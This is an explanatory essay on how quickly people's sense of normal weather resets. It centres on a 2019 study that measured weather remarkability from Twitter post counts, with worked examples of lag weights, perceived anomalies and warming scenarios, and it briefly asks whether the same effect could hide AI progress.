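# How quickly people's sense of normal weather resets, and what that implies for noticing AI progress

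## What does it mean for weather to feel normal?

People judge the weather against what they expect for the place and season. A high of 15°C feels surprisingly warm in a Chicago January and disappointingly cool in a Chicago July, and residents know this without checking records because they have lived there for years. Their expectations can change as they experience more weather. If the climate warms slowly and expectations keep up, a place can become much hotter while its residents still find the weather ordinary. Climate scientists, psychologists, ecologists and political scientists have all studied parts of this problem, but for a long time nobody answered its most basic question, which is how many years of weather shape a person's sense of normal.

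### Anomalies and baselines

Climate scientists measure how unusual a temperature is by its anomaly, which is the observed temperature minus a chosen baseline for the same place and time of year. Anyone with a thermometer can measure the temperature, but people can reasonably disagree about which baseline to use.

A fixed baseline is a comparison period that never changes, such as 1981 to 2010. A shifting baseline moves as recent experience replaces older experience. A simple example is the average of the last five years, which drops its oldest year each time a new one is added.

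In an invented town, the daily high in the third week of October averaged 18.0°C between 1981 and 2010. In the last five years, the same week had average highs of 19.5, 21.0, 20.0, 21.5 and 20.5°C, for an overall average of 20.5°C. This year it averaged 21.0°C. That is 3.0°C above the 1981–2010 average, which makes it a notably warm week, but only 0.5°C above the average of the last five years, two of which were at least as warm. Somebody who moved to the town six years ago has never known the older, cooler week. A neighbor who has lived there since 1981 could, in principle, judge the week by either standard.

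Meteorologists' own normals are partly a matter of convention. In *Unstable climates* (2009), the geographer Mike Hulme and colleagues traced how the idea of a statistical "normal" climate arose in meteorology. They used historical and projected UK climates to show that the choice of baseline affects how people interpret past and future climate change, and argued that this choice reflects cultural, political and psychological preferences as much as scientific ones.

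Some climatologists also argue for shorter baselines because they predict the coming season better than a 30-year average does. In a warming climate, a resident who expects next October to resemble the last few has a better forecast than the average of 1981 to 2010 would give. But comparing each October only with the last few is a poor way to detect that Octobers have changed.

### Which baseline do ordinary people use?

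Many researchers wanted to know whether unusual weather changes people's opinions about global warming, so they needed a baseline for normal weather. Before 2019 they had suggested a person's own lifetime, the most recent 30 years, and a trailing mean (an average over the years just past that moves forward with time). *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) lists these options, then estimates the baseline from the number of Twitter posts about the weather.

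The lifetime proposal has an elaborate version. Frame, Joshi and colleagues (2017), in *Population-based emergence of unfamiliar climates*, took the warming that climate models project for each place and divided it by the natural year-to-year variation in that place's annual temperature. They named the results according to what a person could expect to have lived through:

- When the average has risen by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average), the climate is "unusual". Under the old climate, a year warmer than the new average came along about once in six.
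- At two standard deviations it is "unfamiliar", and the old climate would have produced such a year about once in 44.
- At three it is "unknown". Such a year would have turned up about once in 740 years, far longer than anybody lives.

By this measure, about half of the world's population would be experiencing unfamiliar climates by around 2030. The calculation compares every future year with one fixed period, 1986 to 2005, so it shows what would be unfamiliar to a person who remembered those two decades accurately and kept using them as the standard. A climate model can't be used to determine whether real people do that.

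Climate scientists commonly use a 30-year baseline for normal weather, and several opinion researchers adopted it. Bohr (2017), in *Is it hot in here or is it just me?*, listed earlier opinion studies with baselines of one, ten, 30 and 38 years and noted that there was no established standard. Bohr chose five years, reasoning that opinion depends on the climate people have come to expect and talk about, which may differ from the official normal. The study combined monthly temperatures for the 48 contiguous US states with four national surveys from 2013 and 2014. Disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about whether humans cause global warming was greatest in states where the month was much colder or warmer than its five-year average.

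Bohr then tested whether the result depended on the baseline. Comparing each month with the same month one year earlier gave nearly identical results. With a ten-year baseline, the partisan split remained, but Republican denial of a human cause was now stronger in unusually cold months and weaker in unusually warm ones.

This is a sensible check on a finding about politics, but it doesn't show which baseline people use to judge the weather. Two different baselines did about equally well, and the outcome was a political attitude that depends far more on party than on temperature. To measure what a person considers normal, a researcher has to leave the length of the baseline open and estimate it from people's reactions to the weather. Moore and colleagues reported that nobody had yet done this.

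### From fish to weather

The idea that a standard of comparison can shift unnoticed became well known through fisheries science. In a one-page 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as natural and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as its baseline. Each generation therefore records a modest decline and misses the total. As a remedy, Pauly suggested using anecdotes. Scientists tended to discard old reports of abundance because they were not data, but these reports preserve a baseline that no working scientist has seen.

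Pauly's syndrome occurs when people who remember a sea with more fish retire and die, and people who never saw it take over, without anyone having to forget anything. But a baseline could also shift within one life, if a person's sense of normal drew mainly on recent years. Conservation researchers call the first form generational amnesia and the second personal amnesia. Generational amnesia can move only as fast as the population turns over, which takes decades, and a conversation with a grandparent can partly undo it. Personal amnesia could set in within a few years, and a grandparent could not help correct it because their sense of normal would have shifted too.

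Researchers have studied the generational form far more. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, found 73 quantitative studies that compared older and younger people's views of the environment, covering 30 countries and containing 77 separate measures. Some studies asked people what condition they considered normal or healthy. Others asked how much people thought the environment had changed, which is a less direct measure of the same thing. Thirteen of the 77 measures gave unclear or conflicting results. In 55 of the remaining 64 (86%), older people held the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a better environment or reported more decline. In the other nine, younger people held the higher baseline, but most of those results were not statistically significant.

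The pattern appeared in 22 of 23 measures of fish stocks and other depleted resources, but it was weaker for climate. Older people held higher baselines in 24 of the 31 climate measures that Soga and Gaston could classify. Another 11 were unclear, so a clear generational gap appeared in 24 of 42, or 57%. The size of the gap also varied widely. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while researchers elsewhere found almost no difference.

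These figures are tentative. The literature was too varied for a meta-analysis, so Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result, which gives a small survey as much weight as a large one and a slight gap as much weight as a wide one. Fisheries researchers who looked for an age gap and found none may not have published the result. Farmers, fishers and others in primary industries supplied 39 of the 42 climate measures, and only one of the 42 came from a high-income country. People whose harvest depends on rain may well keep better track of it than office workers do.

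Older people may also recall a past that never existed, a bias known as the memory illusion effect. Testing for it requires historical records from each site, which most of the studies did not provide. Soga and Gaston doubt that it explains much, since almost all of the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a reasonable argument that the answers point in the right direction, but people can still exaggerate the size of a real decline. The studies also questioned different age groups at a single moment instead of following the same people through time. From that alone, one cannot tell whether a population's baseline is falling or whether old and young people differ for some lasting reason.

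The age gap is also hard to reconcile with an extreme version of the personal form, in which everybody's normal contains only the last few years. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old in the same village would then share the same normal, and surveys would find no difference between them, but mostly they do find one. Perhaps this is because a survey question makes people think back, while stepping outside on a warm morning does not. A farmer might be able to describe the cooler summers of childhood in detail and still find nothing odd about today's heat. Surveys of remembered change cannot test this because they ask people to remember. Testing it requires evidence of how people react to the weather when no one has asked them about the past.

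### The frog, and why noticing matters

The popular image for this is the boiling frog. In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water leaps out, but one placed in tepid water that is gently heated stays until it cooks. People have told the story to argue against easing the Cold War, to recommend stockpiling food and, very often, to explain inaction on climate change.

Real frogs do not behave this way, though the story has some 19th-century laboratory work behind it. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25°C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. Goltz heated the water quickly, by almost 4°C a minute. A few years later other German experimenters reported that intact frogs would also stay if the heating was slow enough. In two trials in 1875, Carl Fratscher took more than two hours to heat the water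 from about 20°C to between 36 and 38°C, by which point the frogs had stopped breathing.

Modern biologists disagree with this. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians cope with heat, called the legend entirely incorrect. He said that a frog in water warming by about 1°C a minute grows more and more agitated and jumps out if it can. In a more recent experiment in São Paulo, researchers warmed 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs in a dry container, and all 15 left it. Their body temperature on leaving averaged 35.9°C, regardless of how fast they were heated. These procedures heated frogs faster than Fratscher's did, so they do not exactly repeat the old trials. A frog dropped into boiling water dies rather than jumping out, so the other half of the story is wrong in any case.

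Moore and colleagues use the phrase "boiling frog", which they call apocryphal, to mean that people come to accept the bad effects of a gradual change as normal and never take corrective measures, even though they would have chosen to avoid those effects at the outset. Normalization means no longer finding a condition unusual, whether or not it still does harm, while adaptation to harm means suffering less from it after repeated exposure. The frog in the story is still in danger because it has normalized the hot water without adapting to it.

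Instruments record the warming whether or not anybody notices it, but what people find remarkable may still matter politically. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that governments take up problems in bursts. Awareness of a problem, the available proposals and the political mood develop more or less independently. When they occasionally line up, advocates have a window of opportunity, usually brief, to get something adopted.

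Focused public attention is one thing that opens such windows, and Moore and colleagues base their concern on this. Experts can do little to advance a policy if the public sees no problem, and a public whose sense of normal adjusts quickly may see none even as conditions steadily worsen. This argument depends on people learning about climate change by feeling the weather, but they also learn about it from news, schools and politicians. Moore and colleagues concede that the link from unremarkable weather to belief or policy support is not straightforward.

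This raises two questions. The first is how many years of experience make up a person's sense of normal weather, and whether that span is short enough to hide a warming trend from the people living through it. The second is whether something similar hides progress in artificial intelligence, whose capabilities have also risen each year. If people's idea of what a computer can ordinarily do resets as quickly as their idea of an ordinary October, they might see each new system as a small improvement and miss how much has changed overall.

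## How did researchers measure when people stop remarking on the weather?

Twitter, the social network now called X, recorded what people said about the weather without being asked. Frances Moore, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Davis, wanted to know how quickly people get used to changed weather. Nick Obradovich, who studied weather and mood, had already spent years collecting posts and had built a filter to pick out those about weather. According to Twitter's *UC Davis and Max Planck Institute*, a promotional account of the project, the two also worried that people might be less forthcoming if a scientist questioned them directly. Flavio Lehner, a climate scientist, and Patrick Baylis, an economist, joined them for the 2019 study.

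The study assumes that people talk more about weather they find unusual, so the researchers used the number of posts about the weather to measure remarkability, meaning how much comment a temperature provokes. If the same cold week produces many posts in a county that has had mild winters lately, and few in a county that has had several cold ones, then recent winters must be part of what people compare it with. The researchers could then work out how many years back the comparison goes.

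### What they counted

The data consist of 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million users made from devices in the continental United States between March 2014 and the end of November 2016.

Moore and colleagues counted any post as a weather post if it contained at least one word from a list. The list had "snowmageddon", "scorching" and some 250 other words, according to Mongabay's *Study finds people quickly shrug off extreme weather as normal* (2019).

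This method makes many mistakes, since words like "cool" and "storm" have other uses. Moore and colleagues read 6,000 posts to check the sorting. *Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by an overlapping team, gives an idea of how large the errors can be. It found a weather word in about 4% of its Twitter posts, but when the researchers read 1,000 of those, only about 28% were about the weather. They also read 1,000 posts without a weather word, and 0.2% of those were about the weather. These figures imply that the word list caught roughly 85% of the posts about the weather, along with a much larger number of irrelevant ones.

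If the 2019 list performed similarly, the irrelevant posts would make every effect look smaller than it was. Suppose 28 of every 100 counted posts are about the weather and a cold week adds ten more. The total count rises by 10%, but the number of weather posts rises by 36%. The study's main estimate, of how quickly comment fades, would hardly change, because the irrelevant posts should shrink the effects of this year's weather and of earlier years' weather in about the same proportion.

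News outlets could also distort the count by posting about whatever their editors find newsworthy. Moore and colleagues inspected a sample of posts and found that media organizations wrote less than 5% of them, too few to produce the results on their own. News coverage may still prompt ordinary users to post, and checking who wrote the posts wouldn't reveal that.

Later work on floods gives some reason to trust post counts as a measure of what residents notice. Moore and Obradovich (2020), in *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds*, counted posts with flood words in Atlantic and Gulf coast counties over the same 33 months and compared them with tide gauge readings. Flood posts increased steeply once the tide passed the official level for minor flooding. In most counties, the tide height at which posts picked up was statistically indistinguishable from the official level.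 Near Beaumont, Texas, though, flood posts increased at tides half a metre below it. When Moore and Obradovich read those posts, they found at least ten moderately or very serious floods, with canceled classes and dangerous roads, although the local gauge had never reached the official level. In Wilmington, North Carolina, the gauge passed the official level every four or five days, but that flooding affected only one minor road, and residents' posts indicated noticeable floods about half as often.

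### Weeks, counties and a fixed reference

Moore and colleagues grouped the posts by county and week. They chose weeks because people plausibly have a sense of what the end of March or the middle of November is like where they live, but not of what March 27 is like. For temperature, they averaged daily highs over each county and week, using PRISM, a gridded record of US weather that starts in 1981.

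They then gave every county a reference temperature for each week of the year, which was that week's average high from 1981 to 1990. They picked that decade because it was the earliest in the PRISM record. The reference is only a fixed point for measuring anomalies in every later year, including the recent ones that people might remember, so they did not need to assume that anyone in 2015 remembered the 1980s.

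Since the 1980s, some counties have warmed much more than others, and a county's January might have changed a lot while its October hardly changed. The study depends on these differences. If every place and season had warmed by the same amount, people everywhere would have had the same recent history, and nobody could tell whether that history affected what they posted.

### The regression

Moore and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with several others at once. They predicted the logarithm of the number of weather posts in each county and week. With a logarithm, an effect works out as a percentage change, so a large city and a rural county can go into the same calculation. The predictors of interest were temperatures, both current and past. The remaining terms removed other reasons for posts to vary:

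- The number of Twitter users in the county that week accounts for the fact that more users write more posts about everything.
- Rain, cloud cover and relative humidity go in separately, so that the model does not credit temperature with comment that rain provoked.
- Each county has its own constant term, which absorbs anything that stays the same there, such as a population that always talks about the weather a lot.
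- Each state has a term for each month of the year. If Californians always post more about weather in December, this term removes the habit.
- Each year has a term that removes any change common to the whole country, such as a shift in how people use Twitter.

Two hypothetical counties in the same state illustrate what is left after this. In both, the third week of March had an average high of 10°C in the 1980s. From 2011 to 2015, that week averaged 12°C in the first county and 10°C in the second. In March 2016, it averaged 7°C in both, 3°C below the 1980s reference. If residents judged by a long memory, they would find the week equally odd in both places. If they judged by the last few years, they would find it 5°C too cold in the first county and 3°C too cold in the second, and posts would jump more in the first.

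Researchers can make the same comparison within one county if its Januaries have warmed and its Octobers have not, by comparing what residents say about the weather in those two months. This helps with the objection that counties differ in many ways besides their weather. The argument still requires that, after all these controls, nothing else that affects talk about the weather is correlated with recent temperatures.

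Moore and colleagues also accounted for neighboring counties having similar weather. A cold wave that covers most of Minnesota gives dozens of counties nearly the same experience, so they allowed errors to be correlated within each state when they calculated the uncertainty. The 2.18 billion posts make each weekly count reliable, but the precision of the main result depends on how many distinct weather histories the country contains.

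The researchers first ran a simple version of the analysis on the full sample. People commented more on a temperature that was unusual for the place and season than on the same temperature where it was typical. Around 22°C, the middle of the range, people commented equally on unusual warmth and unusual cold. At the ends of the range, they commented most on cold seasons that were colder than usual and hot seasons that were hotter than usual.

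People also commented more on cold and less on warmth where the last five years had been warmer than the 1980s reference, and the pattern reversed where those years had been cooler. This is consistent with people's expectations following recent weather, but the researchers, like Bohr, had chosen the five-year period themselves. Their next model did not fix the length of the period in advance.

### The distributed lag model

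A distributed lag model estimates separately how much conditions one period ago, two periods ago and so on affect an outcome today. Each delay is called a lag. Epidemiologists use such models because heat and air pollution can affect health for days. In *Distributed lag non-linear models*, Gasparrini, Armstrong and Kenward (2010) applied one to temperature and deaths in New York from 1987 to 2000, with lags of up to 30 days. Heat raised deaths very strongly and immediately, while cold had its largest effect two or three days later. The researchers added up a temperature's effects at every lag to get its total effect.

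Weather can have one effect immediately and the opposite effect later. A heat wave may kill frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later, so deaths rise at first and then dip below their usual level. The total effect is therefore smaller than the immediate one. Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern over years. People comment more on the weather during a cold week, but similar cold several years earlier reduces how much they comment now.

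For each county and week, they used the anomalies in that same week over the previous 15 years. For posts in 2014, the earliest of these years is 1999. In a simplified form that treats each effect as a straight line, the model is

log(weather posts) = b₀A₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + … + b₁₅A₁₅ + controls

A₀ is this year's anomaly, A₁ is last year's, and so on. Each b is an estimate of how strongly that year's anomaly affects the number of posts now. A trailing average of the last five years would be a special case in which b₁ to b₅ are equal and every later b is zero.

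The simplified form also shows why using the 1980s as the reference makes little difference. Each anomaly is a temperature minus the same reference, R. If the effects of past years exactly cancel the current year's effect, the b's add up to zero and R drops out of the sum. The number of posts then depends only on how this year's temperature compares with those of earlier years. If past years canceled only half of the current effect, R would still affect the sum, and people would appear to judge the weather partly by an older standard.

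The actual model is more flexible. The response to temperature can be nonlinear, so an anomaly of 6°C need not have twice the effect of one of 3°C. The effects also change smoothly from one lag to the next. Gasparrini and colleagues explain that estimating every lag independently often gives very imprecise results, because neighboring periods tend to resemble each other and the model can't separate their effects. Smoothing removes much of this imprecision by using information from neighboring lags to estimate each one. It also makes the edges of a window of "two to eight years" less sharp than the phrase suggests.

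### An invented example

In a made-up example, a week 3°C colder than the reference raises the number of weather posts in a county by 10%. The same cold one year ago makes no difference, but the same cold two to eight years ago reduces the increase by 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. These reductions add up to 10 points, so the increase disappears if the county has had the same cold in each of the past eight years.

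| Years in a row with the same cold, before this year | Points taken off | Extra comment left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 6 | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 2% |
| 5 | 9 | 1% |
| 6 | 9.5 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 9.8 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 10 | 0% |

After five straight years of cold, about 1 point is left of the original 10, which nobody would notice in practice. The table also helps explain why some accounts of the study give the answer as five years and others as eight. In Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, Moore said that comments start to decline after two years in a row and have disappeared after eight. The published paper puts the change at roughly five years. Both descriptions fit a curve like this one, which drops quickly at first and then has a long, nearly flat tail.

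Cold weeks can count even if they don't come in consecutive years. If the county had only one such week, four years ago, the model subtracts 2 points, leaving 8. If its only one was 12 years ago, the model subtracts nothing.

Now suppose that the previous eight years were all 3°C warmer than the reference, and that mild years have effects equal and opposite to those above. This year the week matches its 1980s average, so its anomaly is zero. The model still predicts 10% more comment than usual, because the week is cold compared with the last eight years. Lehner made the same point about real winters in Hosansky (2019), *Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate*, saying that people may now post about a day that seems exceptionally cold but would have been normal a few decades ago.

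### What they found in cold weather

People reacted differently at the two ends of the temperature range, so Moore and colleagues fitted the lag model separately to cold and hot conditions. The cold sample was the coldest quarter of the data, where the reference temperature for the week was below 13.6°C. That threshold refers to daily highs, so the sample includes many spring and fall weeks as well as winter ones.

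In these weeks, people posted more when it was colder than usual, but cold two to eight years earlier reduced the number of posts about cold today. Together, these effects imply that people in a county no longer find the same cold remarkable after more than five consecutive years. Moore and colleagues estimated the lagged effects precisely, and the results held up when they changed the form of the temperature response and the structure of the lags. Unusually mild weeks in cold seasons produced an equal and opposite pattern, which is why the numbers in the invented example are mirrored.

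The researchers illustrated the fading with an anomaly of 3°C below the reference. About 20% of weeks in the cold sample were at least that cold, so the estimate draws on many observations. About half were within 3°C of the reference, and roughly 30% were more than 3°C above it. Unusually mild weeks therefore outnumbered unusually cold ones by about three to two, as one would expect three decades into a warming trend.

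Last year's weather seems not to count, which is a little surprising because someone with a short memory might be expected to rely on it most. Weather from two to four years back mattered most, and Moore and colleagues took this as support for recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. They later used the cold-weather estimates as the weights in their learning rule, which computes a perceived normal from past temperatures.

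### What they found in hot weather

For the hot sample, Moore and colleagues took the hottest quarter of the data, where the reference temperature was above 28.3°C, and kept only weeks with relative humidity above 80%, because humid heat is harder on the body. At that humidity, the heat index, an estimate of how hot the air feels, is about 32°C when the temperature is 28.3°C.

In hot, humid weeks, people posted more about the weather when it was hotter than usual, and this effect faded even faster than the effect for cold. But the sample was smaller, and the estimates for the lagged years were less precise. The example anomaly was also rarer, since only about one hot, humid week in 20 was at least 3°C above the reference. The results support the conclusion that comment on humid heat fades within a few years, but not that it fades faster than comment on cold.

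When Moore and colleagues dropped the humidity limit and used all hot weeks, the immediate effect of heat on posts shrank and the estimates became less certain, especially for the lagged years. They suggested two possible reasons. Dry heat is less uncomfortable, so people may have less to remark on. Dropping the limit also brings in hot southwestern states such as Texas and Arizona, where most people have air conditioning and may hardly feel an unusual week.

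Either reason would make sense, but both leave the evidence for heat weaker than the evidence for cold. In the wider hot sample, people's posts give little indication of how long they remember heat. Most public worry about a warming climate is about heat, yet the estimate of two to eight years comes from cool and cold weeks. Moore and colleagues sensibly preferred the cold estimate because it was more precise and, since it showed slower fading, avoided exaggerating how fast people adjust. But using it to estimate how soon Americans will stop remarking on hotter summers requires assuming that people adjust to heat at least as fast as to cold, which the data from hot, humid weeks support only loosely.

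### Nobody watched the comments fade

News reports often described the result as though researchers had followed people for years and seen them lose interest. UC Davis' own press release, *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, said that weather that "persisted year after year" drew less comment. Readers could picture a town posting often about its first strange winter, a little less about the second, and hardly at all about the fifth.

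The data cover only 33 months, which is too short to observe a five-year decline. A given week in January appears twice, in 2015 and 2016, and a week in July appears three times. The regression also includes a term for each year to remove any change in weather talk that was common to the whole country between 2014 and 2016. If Americans had posted half as much about the weather in 2016 as in 2014, the regression would have removed that drop as a change in Twitter habits.

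Moore and colleagues compared places and seasons with different weather histories. The posts cover less than three years, but the temperature records go back decades, so the researchers knew what weather each county had experienced before the first post. In Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia*, Moore said that a recent history of abnormal temperatures "reduces the probability you'll tweet about the weather". A forester does something similar when estimating how a species grows by measuring trees of many ages on a single afternoon. This gives the right growth curve if the young trees will grow under much the same conditions as the old ones did.

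The fading curve is also a sum of separate estimates, so it doesn't track any one county through five identical years. Few counties can have had such a run. If one cold-season week in five is at least 3°C below the reference, and years were independent, five such years in a row would happen about once in 3,000 cases. Cold years cluster somewhat, so the real chance is probably higher, but still small. Most of the evidence comes from counties that had one or two cold years in the previous eight, and the model combines these estimates to predict the effect of a full run.

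The researchers used each county's weather history, not each person's. Somebody who moved from Florida to Minnesota last month therefore counts as having 15 years of Minnesota winters, one of several doubts the sociologist Aaron McCright raised in Route Fifty's *Why Americans Might Never Notice Climate Change’s Hotter Weather* (2019). The researchers could only see how a county's posts varied with its recent weather, and they inferred from this what its residents had come to expect.

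## What does a short memory do to a steady warming trend?

Moore and colleagues turned their estimates of how past weather dampens comment into a formula for the temperature people expect. Their learning rule is a weighted average of earlier years:

perceived normal in year y = w₂ × T(y − 2) + w₃ × T(y − 3) + … + w₈ × T(y − 8)

T is the temperature in one county during one week of the year. For the last week of January 2016, the formula takes a weighted average of the temperatures in the last weeks of January from 2008 to 2014. Each weight w is one past year's share of that average, and the seven weights add up to 1. The perceived anomaly is this year's temperature minus the perceived normal.

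The researchers weighted each past year by dividing its estimated effect by the total for all seven years. In the made-up county, cold two to eight years ago took 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points off a 10-point rise in comment, so the weights are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Temperatures from two to four years ago therefore supply 80% of the perceived normal. The study's own weights also favor those three years, though not in exactly these proportions.

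The researchers took these weights from the more precise cold sample and applied them to every season. If people get used to heat faster than to cold, the weights overstate how warm summers will seem.

### Why the gap stops growing

Suppose the temperature rises by the same amount, g, every year. Two years ago it was 2g lower than it is now, three years ago 3g lower, and eight years ago 8g lower. The perceived normal averages those years, so the perceived anomaly is

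w₂ × 2g + w₃ × 3g + … + w₈ × 8g = g × (2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈)

The sum in brackets is the mean lag, the average age in years of the experience that makes up the perceived normal. With the invented weights it is 3.47 years, so the perceived anomaly is 3.47 times one year's warming, however long the warming has lasted.

Someone who follows a walker three and a half minutes behind stays the same distance back, however far they go. The distance changes only if the walker changes speed.

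If a stable climate starts to warm by 0.06°C a year, the numbers look like this:

| Years since warming began | Rise above the old average | Rise in the perceived normal | Perceived anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06°C | 0.00°C | 0.06°C |
| 2 | 0.12°C | 0.00°C | 0.12°C |
| 4 | 0.24°C | 0.05°C | 0.19°C |
| 8 | 0.48°C | 0.27°C | 0.21°C |
| 20 | 1.20°C | 0.99°C | 0.21°C |
| 50 | 3.00°C | 2.79°C | 0.21°C |

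The perceived anomaly nearly reaches its maximum after four years. After 50 years, people in this climate live with 3°C of warming but perceive only 0.2°C of it.

The exact weights matter little to this result. Any weights spread over years two to eight give a mean lag between two and eight years, so the perceived anomaly would level off somewhere between 0.12 and 0.48°C. The anomaly eventually levels off with any moving baseline of fixed length, but at a higher value when the baseline is longer. If people compared each year with the average of the previous 30, the anomaly would settle at 0.93°C. If they compared each year with the average over their whole lives, it would keep growing as they aged, at about half the pace of the warming.

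The result depends much more on the weights adding up to 1. Dividing by their total ensures this, but it also assumes that people's old standard eventually disappears completely. The data approximately support that assumption, since people comment less on a repeated cold anomaly until the effect is no longer detectable, but a small part of the old standard could remain undetected. Suppose people gave 10% of the weight to the climate before the warming began and 90% to the last two to eight years. After 50 years the perceived anomaly would be 0.49°C instead of 0.21°C, and it would still be rising. A memory that fades completely and one that fades by 90% would be hard to tell apart in 33 months of posts, but they lead to quite different outcomes over a century.

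### What scatter adds

People might still notice the warming if every year were exactly 0.21°C warmer than expected. But real years vary around the trend, so some are cooler than the perceived normal even while the climate warms.

The share of such years follows from the size of the perceived anomaly and the size of the scatter. Suppose each year deviates from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, independently of other years. This year's deviation affects the perceived anomaly directly. Deviations in earlier years affect it too, because they are part of the perceived normal, although averaging makes them smaller. If the deviations follow a bell curve, then

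share of cool years = Φ( −(g × mean lag) / (σ × √(1 + w₂² + w₃² + … + w₈²)) )

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, where x is measured in standard deviations from the center. With the invented weights, the square root is 1.11. If the scatter is 0.3°C, the denominator is 0.333°C. The numerator is 0.208°C, so the result is Φ(−0.62), or about 27%.

To someone with a short memory, about one year in four would feel cooler than normal, and this share would not change as long as the warming continued at the same pace. If they kept comparing with the original average instead, only about one year in 44 would fall below it after ten years of warming, and about one in 740 after 15 years. By then, the climate would count as "unknown" on the scale that Frame and colleagues proposed.

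Some climate scientists expected people to compare current weather with the weather of decades ago. *Public Perception of Climate Change and the New Climate Dice* (2012) compared recent seasons with those of 1951 to 1980 and found a new category of extremely hot summers, at least three standard deviations above the old average. It concluded that a perceptive person old enough to remember those decades should recognize that the climate had changed. If the learning rule is right, age alone isn't enough, because people who lived through the 1950s now judge the weather mostly by the last few years.

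Scatter also depends on what people notice. The 0.3°C in the example would suit averages over a whole year and a large area, but residents experience particular weeks in one place, which vary much more. The spread of cold-season weeks in the 2019 study implies a standard deviation of around 4°C. With that much scatter and the same warming, 48% of weeks would feel cooler than normal, hardly different from no warming. Even if people judged weeks against the original average, nearly a quarter would still be cool after 50 years and 3°C of warming. Some of the difficulty in noticing a trend from local weather therefore has nothing to do with memory.

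Yearly averages are a better guide, even for people with short memories. If warm and cool years were equally likely, 15 or more years out of 20 would feel warm in only about one 20-year period in 50. If 27% of years felt cool, that would be a typical result. Someone who wrote down each December whether the year had felt warm or cool could detect the trend within a few decades, without remembering any old temperatures. The learning rule describes only how unusual each year seems by itself, so we can't use it to tell whether people keep that kind of count.

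### What the study projected

To see how the rule would work in a realistic future, Moore and colleagues applied it to 40 simulations from one climate model, the Community Earth System Model. All 40 used RCP 8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions continue to rise steeply through the century. The runs differ only in natural variability, so they show 40 ways the weather could turn out under the same emissions. The researchers averaged annual temperatures over the continental United States, weighting each area by its 2015 population.

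They then calculated each year's anomaly twice. The anomalies grew very large by 2100 when measured from a fixed baseline of 1981 to 2010, but stayed only slightly above zero when measured from the perceived normal. Natural variability was large enough that they could not clearly distinguish the second set from zero at any point in the century. On average across the 40 runs, 26% of years were cooler than the perceived normal.

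This is close to the 27% in the invented example, but the match doesn't confirm the example's numbers. With those weights, any climate that warms each year by about a fifth of its scatter gives a share near 26%, whether it warms 0.06°C with a scatter of 0.3°C or 0.1°C with a scatter of 0.5°C.

UC Davis captioned the chart of these results as a comparison between how hot it is getting and how hot people think and feel it is getting. That goes further than the study did. The line for how hot people feel it is getting is a projection from a formula based on how often people posted about cool and cold weeks between 2014 and 2016. The projection assumes that people will keep adjusting at the same pace for the rest of the century. It also reaches higher temperatures than any in the Twitter data, and Moore and colleagues acknowledged that people might respond differently once heat crosses some physiological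 limit. People may still remark on a summer that is dangerous to work in, even if the last few summers were similar.

### Slower and faster warming

RCP 8.5 is also no longer considered a likely future. In 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for the world's main climate-model comparison published a new set without its successor, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote the scientists as judging that SSP5-8.5's emissions "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. The highest new scenario has lower emissions, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the comparison.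 Moore (2022), in *How to model society's response to climate change*, had already called 4 to 5°C increasingly unlikely. The article describes a model of climate and society, built partly on the same learning rule, in which more than 90% of simulations ended the century between 1.8 and 3.0°C above pre-industrial levels.

A reader might expect slower warming to weaken the case that a short memory hides it. The formula implies the reverse. The perceived anomaly shrinks in proportion to the rate, while the scatter stays the same, so more years feel cool:

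| Steady warming per year | Total after 50 years | Perceived anomaly | Years that feel cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12°C | 6.0°C | 0.42°C | 11% |
| 0.06°C | 3.0°C | 0.21°C | 27% |
| 0.03°C | 1.5°C | 0.10°C | 38% |
| 0.00°C | 0.0°C | 0.00°C | 50% |

The study uses RCP 8.5, a high-emissions scenario, which makes its conclusion about perception cautious because warming is easiest to notice when emissions are high. In slower scenarios there is less warming to overlook, but it is also harder to notice.

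Suppose temperatures rise by 3°C over 50 years and then level off. People's sense of normal catches up within eight years. After that, half of all years feel cool, even though they are about 3°C warmer than the original climate. If temperatures then fell slowly, most years would feel cool while still being far hotter than anything people had known at the start.

When warming accelerates, the perceived anomaly grows too, but it follows the current rate of warming instead of the total. It's approximately the mean lag times this year's rate, minus a small amount because warming was slower in the remembered years. If the rate in the example climbed gradually from 0.06 to 0.12°C a year over 50 years, the total warming would reach 4.5°C and the perceived anomaly would rise from 0.21 to 0.41°C. People would find the weather somewhat odder but would still not notice most of the warming.

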